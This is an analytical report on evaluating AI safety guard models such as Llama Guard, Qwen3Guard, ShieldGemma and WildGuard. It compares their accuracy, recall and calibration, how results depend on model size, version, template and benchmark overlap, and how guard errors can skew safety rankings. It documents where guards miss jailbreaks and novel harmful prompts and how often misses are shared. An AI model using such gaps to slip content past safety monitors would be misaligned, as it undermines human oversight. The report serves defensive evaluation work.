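The tasks did not include safety classification, and the measure doesn't carry over to guards. With only two labels, two guards that are both wrong must have given the same answer, so their agreement rate when both are wrong is always 100%. A useful measure is how often both guards are wrong about the same message, compared with what their separate error rates predict. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, write that the security literature on language models had not measured this for any pair of safeguards. Their set of seven defences includes only one guard model.

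Guards from different developers may also share mistakes. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), which is about AI-written software, calls vendor labels weak evidence of independence for three reasons that also apply to guards: vendors train on overlapping public text, fine-tune common base models and evaluate on the same test suites.

### Ten guards from six families

Young (2025) tested ten guards on 1,445 prompts, 935 harmful and 510 benign, in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*. Most of the harmful prompts are jailbreaks from public collections, and most of the benign ones come from ordinary conversations. The set also includes 145 prompts written for the study, and every guard that Young lists did worse on these. Each guard judged each prompt once in its default configuration.

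| Guard | Family | Accuracy | Harmful prompts flagged | Benign prompts allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | Qwen3Guard | 85.3% | 82.0% | 91.2% |
| WildGuard-7B | WildGuard | 82.8% | 78.0% | 91.8% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B | Granite Guardian | 81.0% | 77.1% | 88.0% |
| ShieldGemma-2B | ShieldGemma | 62.4% | 44.9% | 94.3% |
| Nemotron-Safety-8B | Nemotron | 60.7% | 44.8% | 89.8% |
| LlamaGuard-3-1B | Llama Guard | 59.9% | 57.6% | 64.1% |
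| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | Granite Guardian | 55.5% | 49.9% | 65.7% |
| ShieldGemma-9B | ShieldGemma | 54.7% | 32.2% | 95.9% |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | Llama Guard | 48.4% | 21.8% | 97.3% |
| LlamaGuard-7B | Llama Guard | 38.0% | 4.5% | 99.4% |

The plain mean over the ten guards is 62.9%. Averaging within each family and then across the six families gives 67.4%. Llama Guard accounts for most of the difference, because its three low scores have 30% of the weight in the first average and only 17% in the second.

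The mean across families still depends on whether LlamaGuard-7B is included. Young describes it as a community fine-tune rather than an official Meta release. Counting it as its own family gives a mean of 64.0% over seven families, while leaving it out gives 68.3% over six.

Another option is to represent each family by its best member, which gives a mean of 72.0%. This ranks ShieldGemma above Nemotron, reversing their order by family mean. It also favours families with many members, since each extra guard is another chance at a high score. If guards in a family differed only by chance, with a standard deviation of 5 points, the best of three would score about 4 points higher on average than a single guard.

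A family mean can be far from the scores of the family's members. Granite Guardian's two members differ by 25.5 points, which is larger than 12 of the 15 gaps between pairs of family means. The family mean of 68.3% is almost 15 points behind WildGuard, but the better member is less than 2 points behind.

Much of that 25.5-point difference may come from output format. Young used a rule-based parser to turn each guard's output into a verdict but doesn't state how unreadable outputs were scored. The published figures imply that they counted as errors. The smaller Granite guard classified 49.9% of the harmful prompts correctly and, according to the error analysis, allowed only 12.5%, so it apparently gave no readable verdict on the other 37.6%. The same subtraction leaves 8.6% of the benign prompts without a readable verdict. Young also found that in 11% of its responses, this guard answered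 the user instead of classifying the prompt.

A deployed system needs a rule for unreadable outputs. Blocking the message would give the smaller Granite guard an accuracy of 79.8%, only about a point below the larger one's, while letting it through would give 58.5% (both figures are calculated here). Blocking would raise the family mean to 80.4%, close to WildGuard's accuracy. Unreadable outputs may also have affected Nemotron's 60.7%, because 13% to 21% of its outputs were unreadable in a separate test of prompt templates.

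### Regrouping by base lineage

Grouping the guards in Young's table by base lineage instead of guard family moves only one of them. NVIDIA built its 8B Nemotron guard on Llama 3.1, so it joins the three Llama Guards. The Llama lineage then has four of the ten guards and a mean accuracy of 51.8%, compared with a mean of 69.3% over the five lineages.

The 14-guard benchmark by Harsh and colleagues is more informative about lineage because it includes three guards built on Qwen models and three built on Llama models. The Qwen-based guards average 71.4% recall, below the 73.8% of WildGuard, the only Mistral-based guard in the benchmark. But recall depends heavily on how strict a guard is, so the next table uses recall minus false-positive rate.

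| Base lineage | Guards, with recall minus FPR | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen | DynaGuard 0.428, DuoGuard 0.395, Qwen3Guard 0.380 | 0.401 |
| Llama | Nemotron 0.460, GuardReasoner 0.294, Llama Guard 4 0.223 | 0.326 |

The Qwen lineage has the higher mean, but the best of all 14 guards is Nemotron, from the Llama lineage. Llama Guard 4, from the same lineage, is eleventh. Guards built on Llama can therefore be strong or weak, so someone choosing a guard learns little from the name of its base model. Six guards are also too few to rank the two base models, especially since the guards use different versions of them.

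### Does a larger guard do better?

Grouping guards by family can reverse the trend seen across the whole table, an effect known as Simpson's paradox. Suppose one developer's 1B and 4B guards have accuracies of 80% and 84%, while another's 8B and 20B guards have accuracies of 60% and 64%. The larger guard is more accurate in each family. But across all four guards, accuracy tends to fall with size, because the developer with the less accurate guards also makes the larger ones.

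Harsh and colleagues found a correlation of 0.21 between the logarithm of a guard's size and its recall (p = 0.48, 14 guards). They call the relationship inverse, although the coefficient is positive. Their benchmark has one guard from each product line, so it can't show whether recall changes when a developer makes the same guard larger. It is also weak evidence that size doesn't matter across developers, because the 95% confidence interval for the correlation runs from about −0.36 to 0.67.

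Young's ten guards show almost no pooled trend either, with a correlation of about 0.10 between log size and accuracy (calculated here). Within families, the smaller ShieldGemma scored 7.7 points higher than the larger one, and the 1B Llama Guard 3 scored 11.5 points higher than the 8B. Young calls this inverse scaling. The larger Granite guard did better than the smaller one, but it is also a newer version.

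The 1B Llama Guard is more accurate than the 8B on this test set mostly because it flags more prompts, and most of the prompts are harmful. A program that flagged everything would be 64.7% accurate, which is higher than seven of the ten guards. The 1B guard flagged 58% of harmful prompts and 36% of benign ones, compared with 22% and 3% for the 8B guard. Recall minus false positive rate is nearly the same for both, at 0.22 for the 1B and 0.19 for the 8B. At these rates, the 8B guard would be more accurate on a test set with fewer than 48% harmful prompts.

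ShieldGemma's 2B guard caught 12.7 points more of the harmful prompts than the 9B and flagged only 1.6 points more of the benign ones, which makes this result harder to dismiss. The 9B guard would be more accurate only if less than about 11% of the prompts were harmful, though that is likely in ordinary traffic. Young found that the 2B guard's accuracy ranged from 48.6% to 69.3% depending on the prompt template, but didn't repeat that test with the 9B, so comparing the guards using the best template for each could give a different result.

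*Poly-Guard* also ranks the 1B Llama Guard 3 above the 8B, with average F1 scores of 0.485 and 0.423 over eight domains. About half of the benchmark's items are unsafe, so recall and F1 together give an approximate FPR. In the social media subset for messaging and posting platforms such as Instagram and X, the 1B guard flagged about 44% of the unsafe items and 45% of the safe ones, which is no better than chance. The 8B guard flagged about 49% of the unsafe items and 12% of the safe ones. Flagging half of a balanced set at random gives an F1 of 0.5, so the 1B guard's higher average is not evidence that it detects harm better.

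Qwen3Guard allows a cleaner test of the effect of model size because the same version comes in three sizes. The next table shows its average F1 scores in strict and loose mode, as reported in *YuFeng-XGuard*.

| Prompts | Mode | 0.6B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General (ten sets) | Strict | 75.6 | 77.4 | 77.7 |
| General (ten sets) | Loose | 76.2 | 78.2 | 78.1 |
| Multilingual (two sets) | Strict | 79.3 | 84.1 | 85.7 |
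| Multilingual (two sets) | Loose | 61.0 | 64.2 | 65.8 |
| Attacks (three sets) | Strict | 92.0 | 92.9 | 93.7 |
| Attacks (three sets) | Loose | 82.2 | 79.7 | 78.6 |

A guard about 13 times as large scored only 2 points higher on general prompts but 5 or 6 points higher on multilingual ones. On attacks, the largest guard was best in strict mode and worst in loose mode, so the direction of the trend depends on the mode. The larger guards apparently labelled more of the attacks "controversial", which only strict mode counts as unsafe. An evaluator who tested attacks only in loose mode could have reported inverse scaling for this family too.

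These results suggest that a larger guard helps little on general prompts, at least for Qwen3Guard, and more when users write in many languages. They don't support a general claim that smaller guards detect harm better.

### Does a newer version do better?

*Poly-Guard* compares four versions of Llama Guard on items based on Instagram's rules. Average F1 over 23 risk categories rose from 0.294 for the first version to 0.605 for the fourth. Most of the gain came in categories that the first version handled badly, such as misinformation, where F1 rose from 0.045 to 0.692. On hate speech, F1 fell slightly, from 0.777 for version 3 to 0.734 for version 4. *Poly-Guard* concludes that newer versions cover more risks without always improving on the common ones.

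Instagram is a favourable choice for this comparison because Meta makes both the platform and the guard. If all eight of the benchmark's domains count equally, version 2 has the highest average F1 score. The averages for versions 1 to 4 are about 26, 59, 43 and 47 out of 100 (calculated here, using the 8B guard for version 3).

Part of that lead comes from version 2's strictness. In the law domain, it flagged 87% of the unsafe items but also about 92% of the safe ones, so its F1 of 62 there does not show that it can distinguish between them. In human resources, its advantage looks real, because it caught about 39% of the unsafe items and version 4 caught about 26%, while each flagged roughly 9% of the safe ones.

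*YuFeng-XGuard* also reports a lower average F1 for Llama Guard 4 than for Llama Guard 3, with 68.1 compared with 73.6 on general prompts and 67.9 compared with 72.8 on responses. Meta changed the base model, the size and the training between these versions, so the results can't show which change was responsible.

Calibration doesn't improve steadily either. In Liu and colleagues' tests, the average ECE of Llama Guard versions 1 to 3 fell from 28.5% to 22.9% to 16.1% on prompts. On responses it rose slightly, from 22.7% to 23.2% to 24.0%.

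The improvement on prompts comes from the two sets that contain only unsafe prompts. On the HarmBench prompts, ECE fell from 68.1% to 30.3% to 8.8%, most likely because later versions missed fewer of them. On the five mixed sets, average ECE was 19.7%, 20.7% and 19.2%, with no trend. Newer versions of Llama Guard appear to be better at flagging obviously harmful requests, but their confidence has not become more reliable in general.

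### How certain can a comparison of six families be?

When two guards judge the same prompts, a paired test is the right way to compare them. McNemar's test, which Young used, ignores prompts that both guards got right or both got wrong. If only the first guard was right on $b$ prompts and only the second on $c$, the statistic is

$$\chi^2 = \frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c}$$

A value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. The test is more sensitive when guards make the same mistakes, because $b + c$ is then smaller.

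Young reports p < 0.001 for Qwen3Guard against every other guard. WildGuard, the closest, was right on about 36 fewer prompts. If the two guards' mistakes were independent, exactly one guard would have been right on about 390 prompts, giving a test statistic of about 3.3, which is too low for significance. For p < 0.001, that count of prompts can't be much above 125, which means WildGuard also made at least 165 of Qwen3Guard's roughly 212 mistakes. That would be a striking overlap for guards with different developers and base models. Young doesn't give $b$ and $c$, so the overlap can't be checked, and the reported p-value could be wrong instead.

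Another result supports at least some overlap in the guards' mistakes. Seven or more of the ten guards failed on 291 prompts, compared with about 140 expected if all ten made mistakes independently at their published rates (calculated here). But some prompts are harder than others, which makes even unrelated guards fail together. To find out whether guards from the same family share more mistakes than guards from different families, an evaluator would need each guard's verdict on each prompt.

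A paired test shows whether two particular guards differ on prompts like the ones tested, but not whether one developer's guards are generally better than another's. Young's confidence intervals, which extend about 2 points either side of each accuracy, have the same limit. They come from resampling prompts, so they leave out the uncertainty about which guards happened to be in the table.

To include it, an evaluator can resample whole families by drawing six at random, with replacement, from the six in the table, keeping all the members of each, and recalculating the family mean. Repeating this thousands of times gives an interval of very roughly 57% to 78% around the 67.4%. With so few families, this method makes the interval too narrow. Using the t distribution and the spread of the six family means gives 52% to 82%.

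Both intervals are much wider than the 4.5-point gap between the plain mean and the family mean. The two means still measure different things, but neither is a precise estimate for guards in general. The intervals also rely on the six families being a random sample of all guard families, but Young chose well-known public models.

Six families are also too few for most tests that compare groups of families. Suppose three families use one training method and three use another, and every family in the first group scores higher than every family in the second. There are 20 ways to divide six families into two labelled groups of three, and two of them separate the scores this completely. The p-value of a two-sided permutation test therefore cannot be below 0.10, no matter how many prompts the guards judged.

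A hierarchical model estimates variation at several levels together. In a simple version, a guard's score is

$$y_{ij} = \mu + u_i + v_{ij}$$

where $\mu$ is the overall mean, $u_i$ is the effect of family $i$ and $v_{ij}$ is the difference between guard $j$ and its family. A fuller version predicts every verdict and adds a difficulty for each prompt, which helps separate mistakes that guards share because of family from mistakes they share because the prompt is hard. The model gives less weight to extreme results from families with few members.

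Fitting the simple model to Young's accuracies gives a correlation of about 0.42 between members of the same family, so the ten guards provide about as much information as seven independent ones. The correlation estimate is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from below zero to about 0.9. Counting the smaller Granite guard's unreadable outputs as blocks would be enough to raise the estimate to 0.76.

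The model also lowers the Qwen3Guard family's estimate from 85% to about 74%, because only one member was tested and scores vary widely within other families. This reduction is probably too large, since the three sizes of Qwen3Guard scored within about 2 points of each other on general prompts in *YuFeng-XGuard*. The model assumes that scores vary equally within every family, and six families are too few to check that.

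With so few families, showing every member's result under its family heading, with the family mean beside it, is more informative than relying on a fitted model. Readers can then see that the Granite mean averages two very different results.

### A buyer chooses a model, not a family

Family means don't help an operator choose which guard to deploy. An operator picks one guard in one size and version, and the Granite mean of 68.3% describes neither of the Granite guards in the test. The operator should look at the individual guard's recall and FPR at the intended setting, preferably on messages from the operator's own service.

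Family results help an operator judge a guard that nobody has tested yet, such as a new size or version. The spread of scores within the family suggests how well earlier results will predict the new guard's. On general prompts, results for one size of Qwen3Guard predicted those for the other sizes well, but results for Llama Guard 3 were less predictive of Llama Guard 4, which scored more than 5 points lower on the same prompts.

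Family also matters to an operator who wants to add a second guard as a backup. Suppose each of two guards misses 200 of 1,000 unsafe messages. If their misses are independent, 40 messages will get past both. If their misses have a correlation of 0.6, 136 will get past both, and the backup will catch only 64 of the 200 that the first guard missed. A guard from another family with a different policy is a sensible first candidate, but there is evidence that guards from different developers share mistakes, so it may still miss many of the same messages. The operator can check by collecting unsafe messages that the first guard missed and measuring the second guard's recall on them.

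## Does a guard family have an advantage on benchmarks close to its own training data and policy?

A guard usually does better on a benchmark that resembles its training data or shares its policy, but the advantage varies widely. Developers often release a guard and a dataset together, and other researchers then use that dataset to rank rival guards. A guard can also lose points because its policy leaves out harms that the benchmark labels unsafe. Either problem can change a family's rank for reasons unrelated to how well its guards apply their own policies.

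### Training data that overlaps with the test

If a guard's training data included the exact test items, the guard may have memorised their labels, a problem known as contamination. More often, the developer trains on one part of a dataset and an evaluator tests on another. The guard can't have memorised those test items, but it has learned the dataset's writing style and labelling patterns, which other guards may not have been trained on.

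Hu notes that the training data for WildGuard and for Aegis overlaps with the benchmark of the same name. Pham and colleagues drew UniGuard's training cases from four public datasets and tested it on other parts of those datasets. The matrix shows the overlaps that these two works document. "Not checked" means that neither documents an overlap, so confirming whether one exists would require checking the developer's own paper or model card.

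| Guard | WildGuard data | Aegis data | BeaverTails | ToxicChat | OpenAI Moderation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | Overlap | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked |
| Aegis | Not checked | Overlap | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked |
| UniGuard | Overlap | Overlap (version 2.0) | Overlap | Overlap | Not in its fine-tuning data |
| Llama Guard, ShieldGemma, Qwen3Guard, Granite Guardian | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked |

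UniGuard could have more overlaps than its row shows. Pham and colleagues built it from the smallest Qwen3Guard, so any data Alibaba used to train that guard also counts as training data for UniGuard. Despite their similar names, ToxicChat and the ToxiChat benchmark in *Safety-Flag* are different datasets. ToxicChat contains conversations between users and chatbots, while ToxiChat is derived from Reddit.

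In *Safety-Flag*, the four guards' average ECE is 13% when Hu leaves out the overlapping benchmarks and 12.5% with them included (the second figure was calculated for this report). The difference is small, but averaging over four guards could hide a larger benefit to WildGuard or Aegis.

The published averages show that overlap can't explain WildGuard's higher recall than Llama Guard 3. Each average covers six benchmarks of about the same size. WildGuard missed 10.9% of harmful items overall, so it missed at most 13.1% on the other five benchmarks, even if it missed none on its own. Llama Guard 3 missed 34.5% overall, so it missed at least 21.4% on those five, even if it missed everything on the WildGuard benchmark. WildGuard's lead over Aegis, which missed 16.7% overall, may depend on overlap. With both guards' own benchmarks excluded, WildGuard's miss rate could be as high as 16.4%, and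 Aegis's could be lower than that.

Pham and colleagues measured the advantage more directly by changing only the training data. They generated extra training cases from the policies in the training portion of PolicyGuardBench, a benchmark for detecting whether an AI agent's actions broke a written policy. UniGuard's F1 rose 5.5 points on PolicyGuardBench, from 64.8 to 70.3, but only 0.1 and 0.4 points on two benchmarks from other sources. Most of the improvement was therefore specific to the benchmark that supplied the policies.

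Overlap doesn't always help, though. Training UniGuard on 1,000 cases from the four public datasets lowered its F1 by an average of 0.4 points on six tests from those datasets, and by 0.3 points on two tests from elsewhere. There may have been too few cases to make a difference, or Qwen3Guard may already have learned from similar data.

### A guard with a narrower policy than the benchmark

ShieldGemma 9B, whose policy covers four harms, missed 50.2% of the harmful items in *Safety-Flag*. Hu reports that ShieldGemma missed most of the harmful items in BeaverTails, a benchmark in that test with 14 harm categories.

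The same verdicts can score poorly under the benchmark's policy and well under the guard's own. Suppose a guard flags 50 of 100 items labeled harmful and 4 of 100 labeled benign. Of the 50 harmful items it doesn't flag, 40 fall outside its own policy. Under that policy those 40 are safe, so leaving them unflagged is correct.

| | Benchmark's policy | Guard's own policy |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe items | 100 | 60 |
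| Recall | 50% | 83% |
| False-positive rate | 4% | 2.9% |
| Accuracy | 73% | 93% |

The first column matters to an operator who needs to block everything the benchmark counts as harmful, while the second better tests whether the developer built what it intended. The overall error rates in this example resemble ShieldGemma's, but the 40 items outside the policy are invented, so the example doesn't show how much of the 50.2% comes from policy.

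The number of harm categories in a guard's policy is a poor predictor of its recall. Llama Guard 4 has 14 categories, but in the 14-guard benchmark by Harsh and colleagues it had lower recall than the smallest ShieldGemma, which has four. Qwen3Guard, which has ten, came first. Developers divide harms differently, so one broad category in one policy can cover several narrow ones in another.

One remedy is to score guards only on harms that all their policies cover. Recall figures from Harsh and colleagues for eight kinds of harm show how much the choice of harms affects the result. Averaged over violence, suicide and self-harm, hate speech, and sexual content, recall is 93.5% for Qwen3Guard and 73.8% for ShieldGemma, a gap of 20 points, or about half the 38-point gap over the whole benchmark. If harassment replaces suicide and self-harm, the gap grows to 35 points, because ShieldGemma caught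 96% of the suicide and self-harm items but only 17% of the harassment items.

An evaluator should therefore choose the shared harms by reading the guards' policies before looking at any results. The table should still include the full score, because otherwise a guard that covers only a few harms would look as useful as one that covers many.

*Poly-Guard* shows how much a guard's results can change when the rules come from outside its own policy. It extracted more than 1,000 rules from over 150 published policies, then used language models to write examples that break each rule and safe counterparts on the same topics. Llama Guard 4 had an F1 of 62.1 on rules from messaging and posting platforms, but 5.3 on rules from the EU AI Act. ShieldGemma's 9B version scored 43.2 on streaming services and 1.9 on finance.

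The ranking of the guards changes too. WildGuard beat the 3B Granite Guardian on messaging platforms, 76.0 to 71.1, but trailed it on finance, 86.5 to 90.4. A bank would have good reason to prefer the Granite guard on these figures. ShieldGemma's score of 1.9 is a good reason not to use it for financial rules without adapting it, but it isn't evidence that ShieldGemma fails to catch the harms Google designed it for.

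### Public prompts and newly written ones

In the ten-guard test described earlier, Young compared accuracy on 1,300 prompts from public datasets with accuracy on 145 prompts written for the study. Qwen3Guard-8B's accuracy fell from 91.0% to 33.8%, the largest drop among the nine guards in that comparison. Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B had the smallest drop, from 56.2% to 49.7%. Young takes the large drops as a sign of overfitting to public benchmarks and possibly of contamination, but says the test can't prove contamination.

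The two sets also differ in their share of harmful prompts, which is about 62% for the public set and 93% for the new one. (The 62% is based on the stated total. The counts by source add up to 100 more benign prompts.) For reasons unrelated to training data, a program that flagged nothing would fall 32 points in accuracy, from 38.5% on the public prompts to 6.9% on the new ones, and a program that flagged everything would gain 32 points.

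Comparing recall avoids this problem. Young doesn't report recall separately for the two sets, but the published accuracies limit what it could be. Qwen3Guard classified 49 of the 145 new prompts correctly. Only ten of these prompts are benign, so it must have flagged between 39 and 49 of the 135 harmful ones, or 29% to 36%. Subtracting those from the total number of harmful prompts it flagged gives the number it flagged in the public set, and so its recall there. The last two columns of the next table were calculated this way. The table leaves out WildGuard because its published figures are slightly inconsistent.

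| Guard | Accuracy, public | Accuracy, new | Recall, public | Recall, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 90–91% | 29–36% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B | 84.8% | 46.9% | 82–83% | 43–50% |
| ShieldGemma-2B | 66.2% | 27.6% | 48–49% | 22–30% |
| Nemotron-Safety-8B | 64.8% | 24.1% | 48–49% | 19–26% |
| LlamaGuard-3-1B | 60.9% | 51.0% | 58–59% | 47–55% |
| ShieldGemma-9B | 57.5% | 29.7% | 32–34% | 24–32% |
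| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 49–51% | 46–53% |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 21–22% | 19–27% |

The 8B Llama Guard lost 26 points of accuracy, but its recall hardly changed. Its accuracy fell because it lets most prompts through and the new set has few benign ones. Qwen3Guard's drop reflects worse detection, since its recall fell by more than half. With the recall and false-positive rate it had on the public benchmarks, it would have scored about 90% on the new set.

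Young suggests that Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B or the 1B Llama Guard may be the better choice for operators who expect new kinds of attack, because their accuracy fell least. The recall figures don't support that advice. On the new prompts, Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B caught nearly as many harmful prompts as either of them, and over the whole test it made far fewer errors on benign prompts. One reason the two models' accuracy fell least is that it was not far above chance to begin with.

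Contamination is one possible reason for Qwen3Guard's lower recall, but the new prompts are also less openly harmful than most of the public ones. Young, who wrote them, acknowledges a possible bias towards attack styles expected to succeed. Some of the prompts labelled harmful also seem to fall outside ordinary safety policies, so a guard that lets them through may be following its policy rather than failing to detect harm. The people who labelled the new prompts agreed closely (Cohen's kappa of 0.89), but their agreement doesn't show that the guards' policies match their labels.

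The 57-point drop is too large to be due to chance, even with a margin of error of about 8 points either way on the new set. It is good evidence that Qwen3Guard's score on public prompts overstates how well it would do on these new ones, but weak evidence about the cause.

A private test set would separate the causes better if it matched the public one. The evaluator could have people write new prompts with the same mix of harms, share of benign prompts and labelling policy, and have others rate the difficulty of both sets without knowing which is which. If a guard still had much lower recall on the new set, familiarity with the public data would be the most likely explanation. However, outsiders can't check a private set's labels. The evaluator can solve this by publishing the prompts after testing, but then needs a new set for the next test.

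### Official templates and common templates

A guard's template is the fixed text around the message it judges, usually instructions and often a policy. Young ran five guards on all 1,445 prompts with seven templates, five of which were the official templates of the guards' families. The generic template was minimal and belonged to no guard.

| Guard | Official template | Generic template | Best of seven | Range |
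|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 85.8% | 85.9% | 86.8% | 1.0 |
| Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B | 81.1% | 81.8% | 82.3% | 1.2 |
| ShieldGemma-2B | 63.2% | 48.6% | 69.3% | 20.7 |
| Nemotron-Safety-8B | 60.4% | 58.2% | 61.1% | 6.8 |
| LlamaGuard-3-1B | 60.2% | 59.3% | 62.4% | 3.3 |

The top two guards kept their places whichever template Young used. ShieldGemma ranked third, ahead of two other guards, with the developers' official templates, but last with the generic one.

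Qwen3Guard's accuracy varied by 1.0 point across templates, which is close to the variation between runs. Its accuracy was 85.3% in the main test and 85.8% with the official template in the template test. These five guards show no link between coping well with different templates and coping well with new prompts, though Young suggests there may be one. Qwen3Guard had the smallest range across templates and the largest drop on new prompts.

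None of the five guards scored highest with its official template, but this doesn't show that the developers chose badly. Which of seven templates scores best on one test set is partly luck, and a template can raise accuracy on this test set just by making a guard stricter.

The official template is the better default for a ranking because developers train guards to answer in that format and operators will normally use it. A common template gives every guard the same policy, but it can produce answers that the evaluator's software can't read. If a guard accepts a custom policy, an evaluator can often get both benefits by keeping the official format and replacing only the policy text. Hu used each guard's own interface but gave all the general-purpose models one common prompt, so the comparison between guards and general-purpose models also reflects a difference in setup.

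### Policies that were not in the training data

A policy-conditioned test gives the guard a written policy with each item, and the guard classifies whether the text breaks it. This removes the mismatch between the guard's built-in policy and the benchmark's, if the guard can follow the policy it receives. Pham and colleagues used two such tests, PolicyGuardBench and DynaBench, which pairs policies with conversations. They also used ATBench, which contains records of AI agents using tools and has no separate policy.

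The next table gives F1 scores. An asterisk marks a benchmark that shares authors with the guard.

| Guard | ATBench | PolicyGuardBench | DynaBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDoG (4B) | 71.1* | 60.6 | 65.9 |
| PolicyGuard (4B) | 7.1 | 87.6* | 72.0 |
| DynaGuard | 60.5 | 59.3 | 75.5* |
| Qwen3Guard (0.6B) | 9.8 | 4.3 | 56.7 |
| UniGuard (0.6B) | 66.4 | 64.8 | 74.9 |
| GPT-5.2, a general-purpose model | 66.5 | 81.8 | 76.9 |

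AgentDoG, PolicyGuard and DynaGuard each had the highest F1 of any guard on the benchmark that shares its authors. PolicyGuard was 28 points ahead of DynaGuard on PolicyGuardBench and 3.5 points behind it on DynaBench. One guard being better overall can't explain this 32-point swing. It probably reflects both some benefit from familiar data and a legitimate difference in purpose, since PolicyGuard was built to judge agents and DynaGuard to apply user-written rules.

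UniGuard is a fairer test of unfamiliar policies because none of these policies were in its training data. Pham and colleagues rewrote each of their 1,000 safety cases in several formats, including a prompt, a conversation and a record of an agent's actions. During training, they rewarded the guard for representing versions of the same case similarly and penalised overconfidence more heavily than underconfidence. Without the reward for similar representations, F1 fell from 64.8 to 37.6 on PolicyGuardBench and from 74.9 to 64.4 on DynaBench.

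UniGuard scores 60.5 points higher than Qwen3Guard on PolicyGuardBench and 18.3 points higher on DynaBench. The PolicyGuardBench gap is so large mainly because Qwen3Guard detected almost none of the violations there. UniGuard's F1 of 64.8 on that benchmark is harder to judge, because flagging every item on a benchmark where half the items are unsafe would give an F1 of 66.7. Recall and FPR would show whether UniGuard does better than flagging everything.

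The calibration results are clearer. UniGuard's ECE was 10.0% on PolicyGuardBench and 5.9% on DynaBench, compared with 41.4% and 39.5% for Qwen3Guard. Pham and colleagues also used their own data to set a confidence threshold below which cases go to a reviewer. They intended UniGuard to classify at least 80% of cases without review. On the two policy benchmarks, it classified 78% and 76% without review, compared with 42% and 41% for a version trained without the confidence penalty.

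On DynaBench, UniGuard's F1 was 74.9 on all cases and 82.3 on the cases it decided by itself. On PolicyGuardBench, F1 rose only from 64.8 to 67.2, so UniGuard's confidence was much less useful there for finding its mistakes. Pham and colleagues claim that UniGuard can handle new formats and policies, but not that it can handle entirely new kinds of harm.

Policy-conditioned tests favour guards trained to read policies. That advantage is fair if the operator plans to write custom rules, but an operator who will use a guard's built-in policy learns more from a test on the harms that policy covers.

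## Can one guard compare the safety of different language model families?

A guard can rank language model families by safety only if it makes errors at about the same rate on every family's responses. If it misses more of one family's unsafe responses, that family looks safer than it is. Recent evidence suggests that a judge's accuracy depends on which model wrote the response. An evaluator can correct for this only with human labels on responses from each family.

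### Safety scores in current use

To score a language model's safety, an evaluator sends it a fixed set of prompts, has a guard judge the responses, and reports the share that the guard classifies as safe. NVIDIA's *Safety Harness Evaluations* documents a tool that does this for two benchmarks, each with a fixed judge. WildGuard judges responses to WildGuardMix prompts, and NVIDIA's Llama Nemotron Safety Guard V2 judges responses to Aegis 2.0 prompts. The code in the documentation divides the number of safe verdicts by the total number of outcomes, apparently including errors, so a response that the judge fails to classify would lower the model's score.

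QCRI, a computing research institute in Qatar, uses Llama Guard 4 in the same way on its aiXamine platform. All the prompts are meant to elicit harmful responses, and they follow Llama Guard 4's own 14 harm categories.

Researchers also treat guard verdicts as correct labels. In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, Bakker and Louizos (2026) used Llama Guard 3 to label responses from six models in the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, then trained probes on the models' internal activations to predict those labels. If Llama Guard 3 makes more errors on one family, a probe that reproduces every label, including the wrong ones, still gets a perfect score.

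These judges miss many harmful responses. *RealGuard* (2026), which presents a competing guard, reports recall on harmful responses of 52.5% for Llama Guard 4 and 72.3% for WildGuard across five benchmarks. If a guard with 52.5% recall never flagged a safe response, a measured rate of 5% unsafe responses would mean a true rate of about 9.5%.

Such figures may not hold for the models under test. According to Liu and colleagues, the responses in two of those five benchmarks, BeaverTails and SafeRLHF, all come from Alpaca models. *OpenGuardrails* (2025), also from the developers of a rival guard, reports an F1 of 87.6 for NVIDIA's judge on Aegis 2.0 responses but only 57.6 on SafeRLHF. The two datasets also differ in their labelling, so the difference in source models may explain only part of that gap.

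### How equally safe families get different scores

Specificity is the share of safe responses that a guard leaves unflagged, or one minus its false-positive rate. If $\theta$ is the true share of unsafe responses, the share that the guard flags is

$$p = \theta \cdot \text{recall} + (1-\theta)(1-\text{specificity})$$

Suppose two families both produce 10% unsafe responses, and the guard's recall is 90% on one and 60% on the other.

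| Per 1,000 responses | Family A | Family B |
|---|---|---|
| Truly unsafe | 100 | 100 |
| Unsafe and flagged | 90 | 60 |
| Safe but flagged (specificity 98%) | 18 | 18 |
| Measured unsafe rate | 10.8% | 7.8% |

Family B appears to produce 28% fewer unsafe responses, although the families are equally safe. B's true rate of unsafe responses could rise to 15% before the guard measured B as less safe than A.

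When unsafe responses are rare, differences in a guard's specificity matter more, because nearly all the responses are safe. Suppose a guard has 90% recall on two families, one with 1% unsafe responses and the other with 2%. If its specificity is 97% on the safer family and 98% on the other, it flags 3.9% of the safer family's responses and 3.8% of the other's, so a one-point difference in specificity is enough to reverse the ranking.

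### Ten response models in one dataset

Liu and colleagues looked for such differences in 2024. They split a set of responses to jailbreak attacks from the HarmBench project by the model that wrote each response, then tested nine guards on ten of the subsets. The table shows three of the guards.

| Response model | Responses | Llama Guard, F1 | Llama Guard, ECE | Aegis Defensive, F1 | WildGuard, F1 |
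|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 69 | 44.4% | 10.5% | 31.2% | 80.0% |
| Solar | 45 | 54.2% | 49.4% | 71.2% | 88.5% |
| Baichuan2 | 64 | 57.8% | 26.9% | 60.3% | 82.0% |
| OpenChat | 38 | 60.6% | 40.3% | 78.3% | 88.9% |
| Orca 2 | 65 | 62.7% | 26.4% | 65.8% | 84.8% |
| Vicuna | 68 | 64.0% | 28.0% | 63.3% | 89.9% |
| Qwen | 62 | 66.7% | 23.0% | 66.7% | 91.3% |
| Starling | 37 | 66.7% | 46.3% | 84.4% | 92.5% |
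| Zephyr | 33 | 72.7% | 38.5% | 89.3% | 94.5% |
| Koala | 59 | 74.6% | 27.4% | 69.9% | 81.6% |

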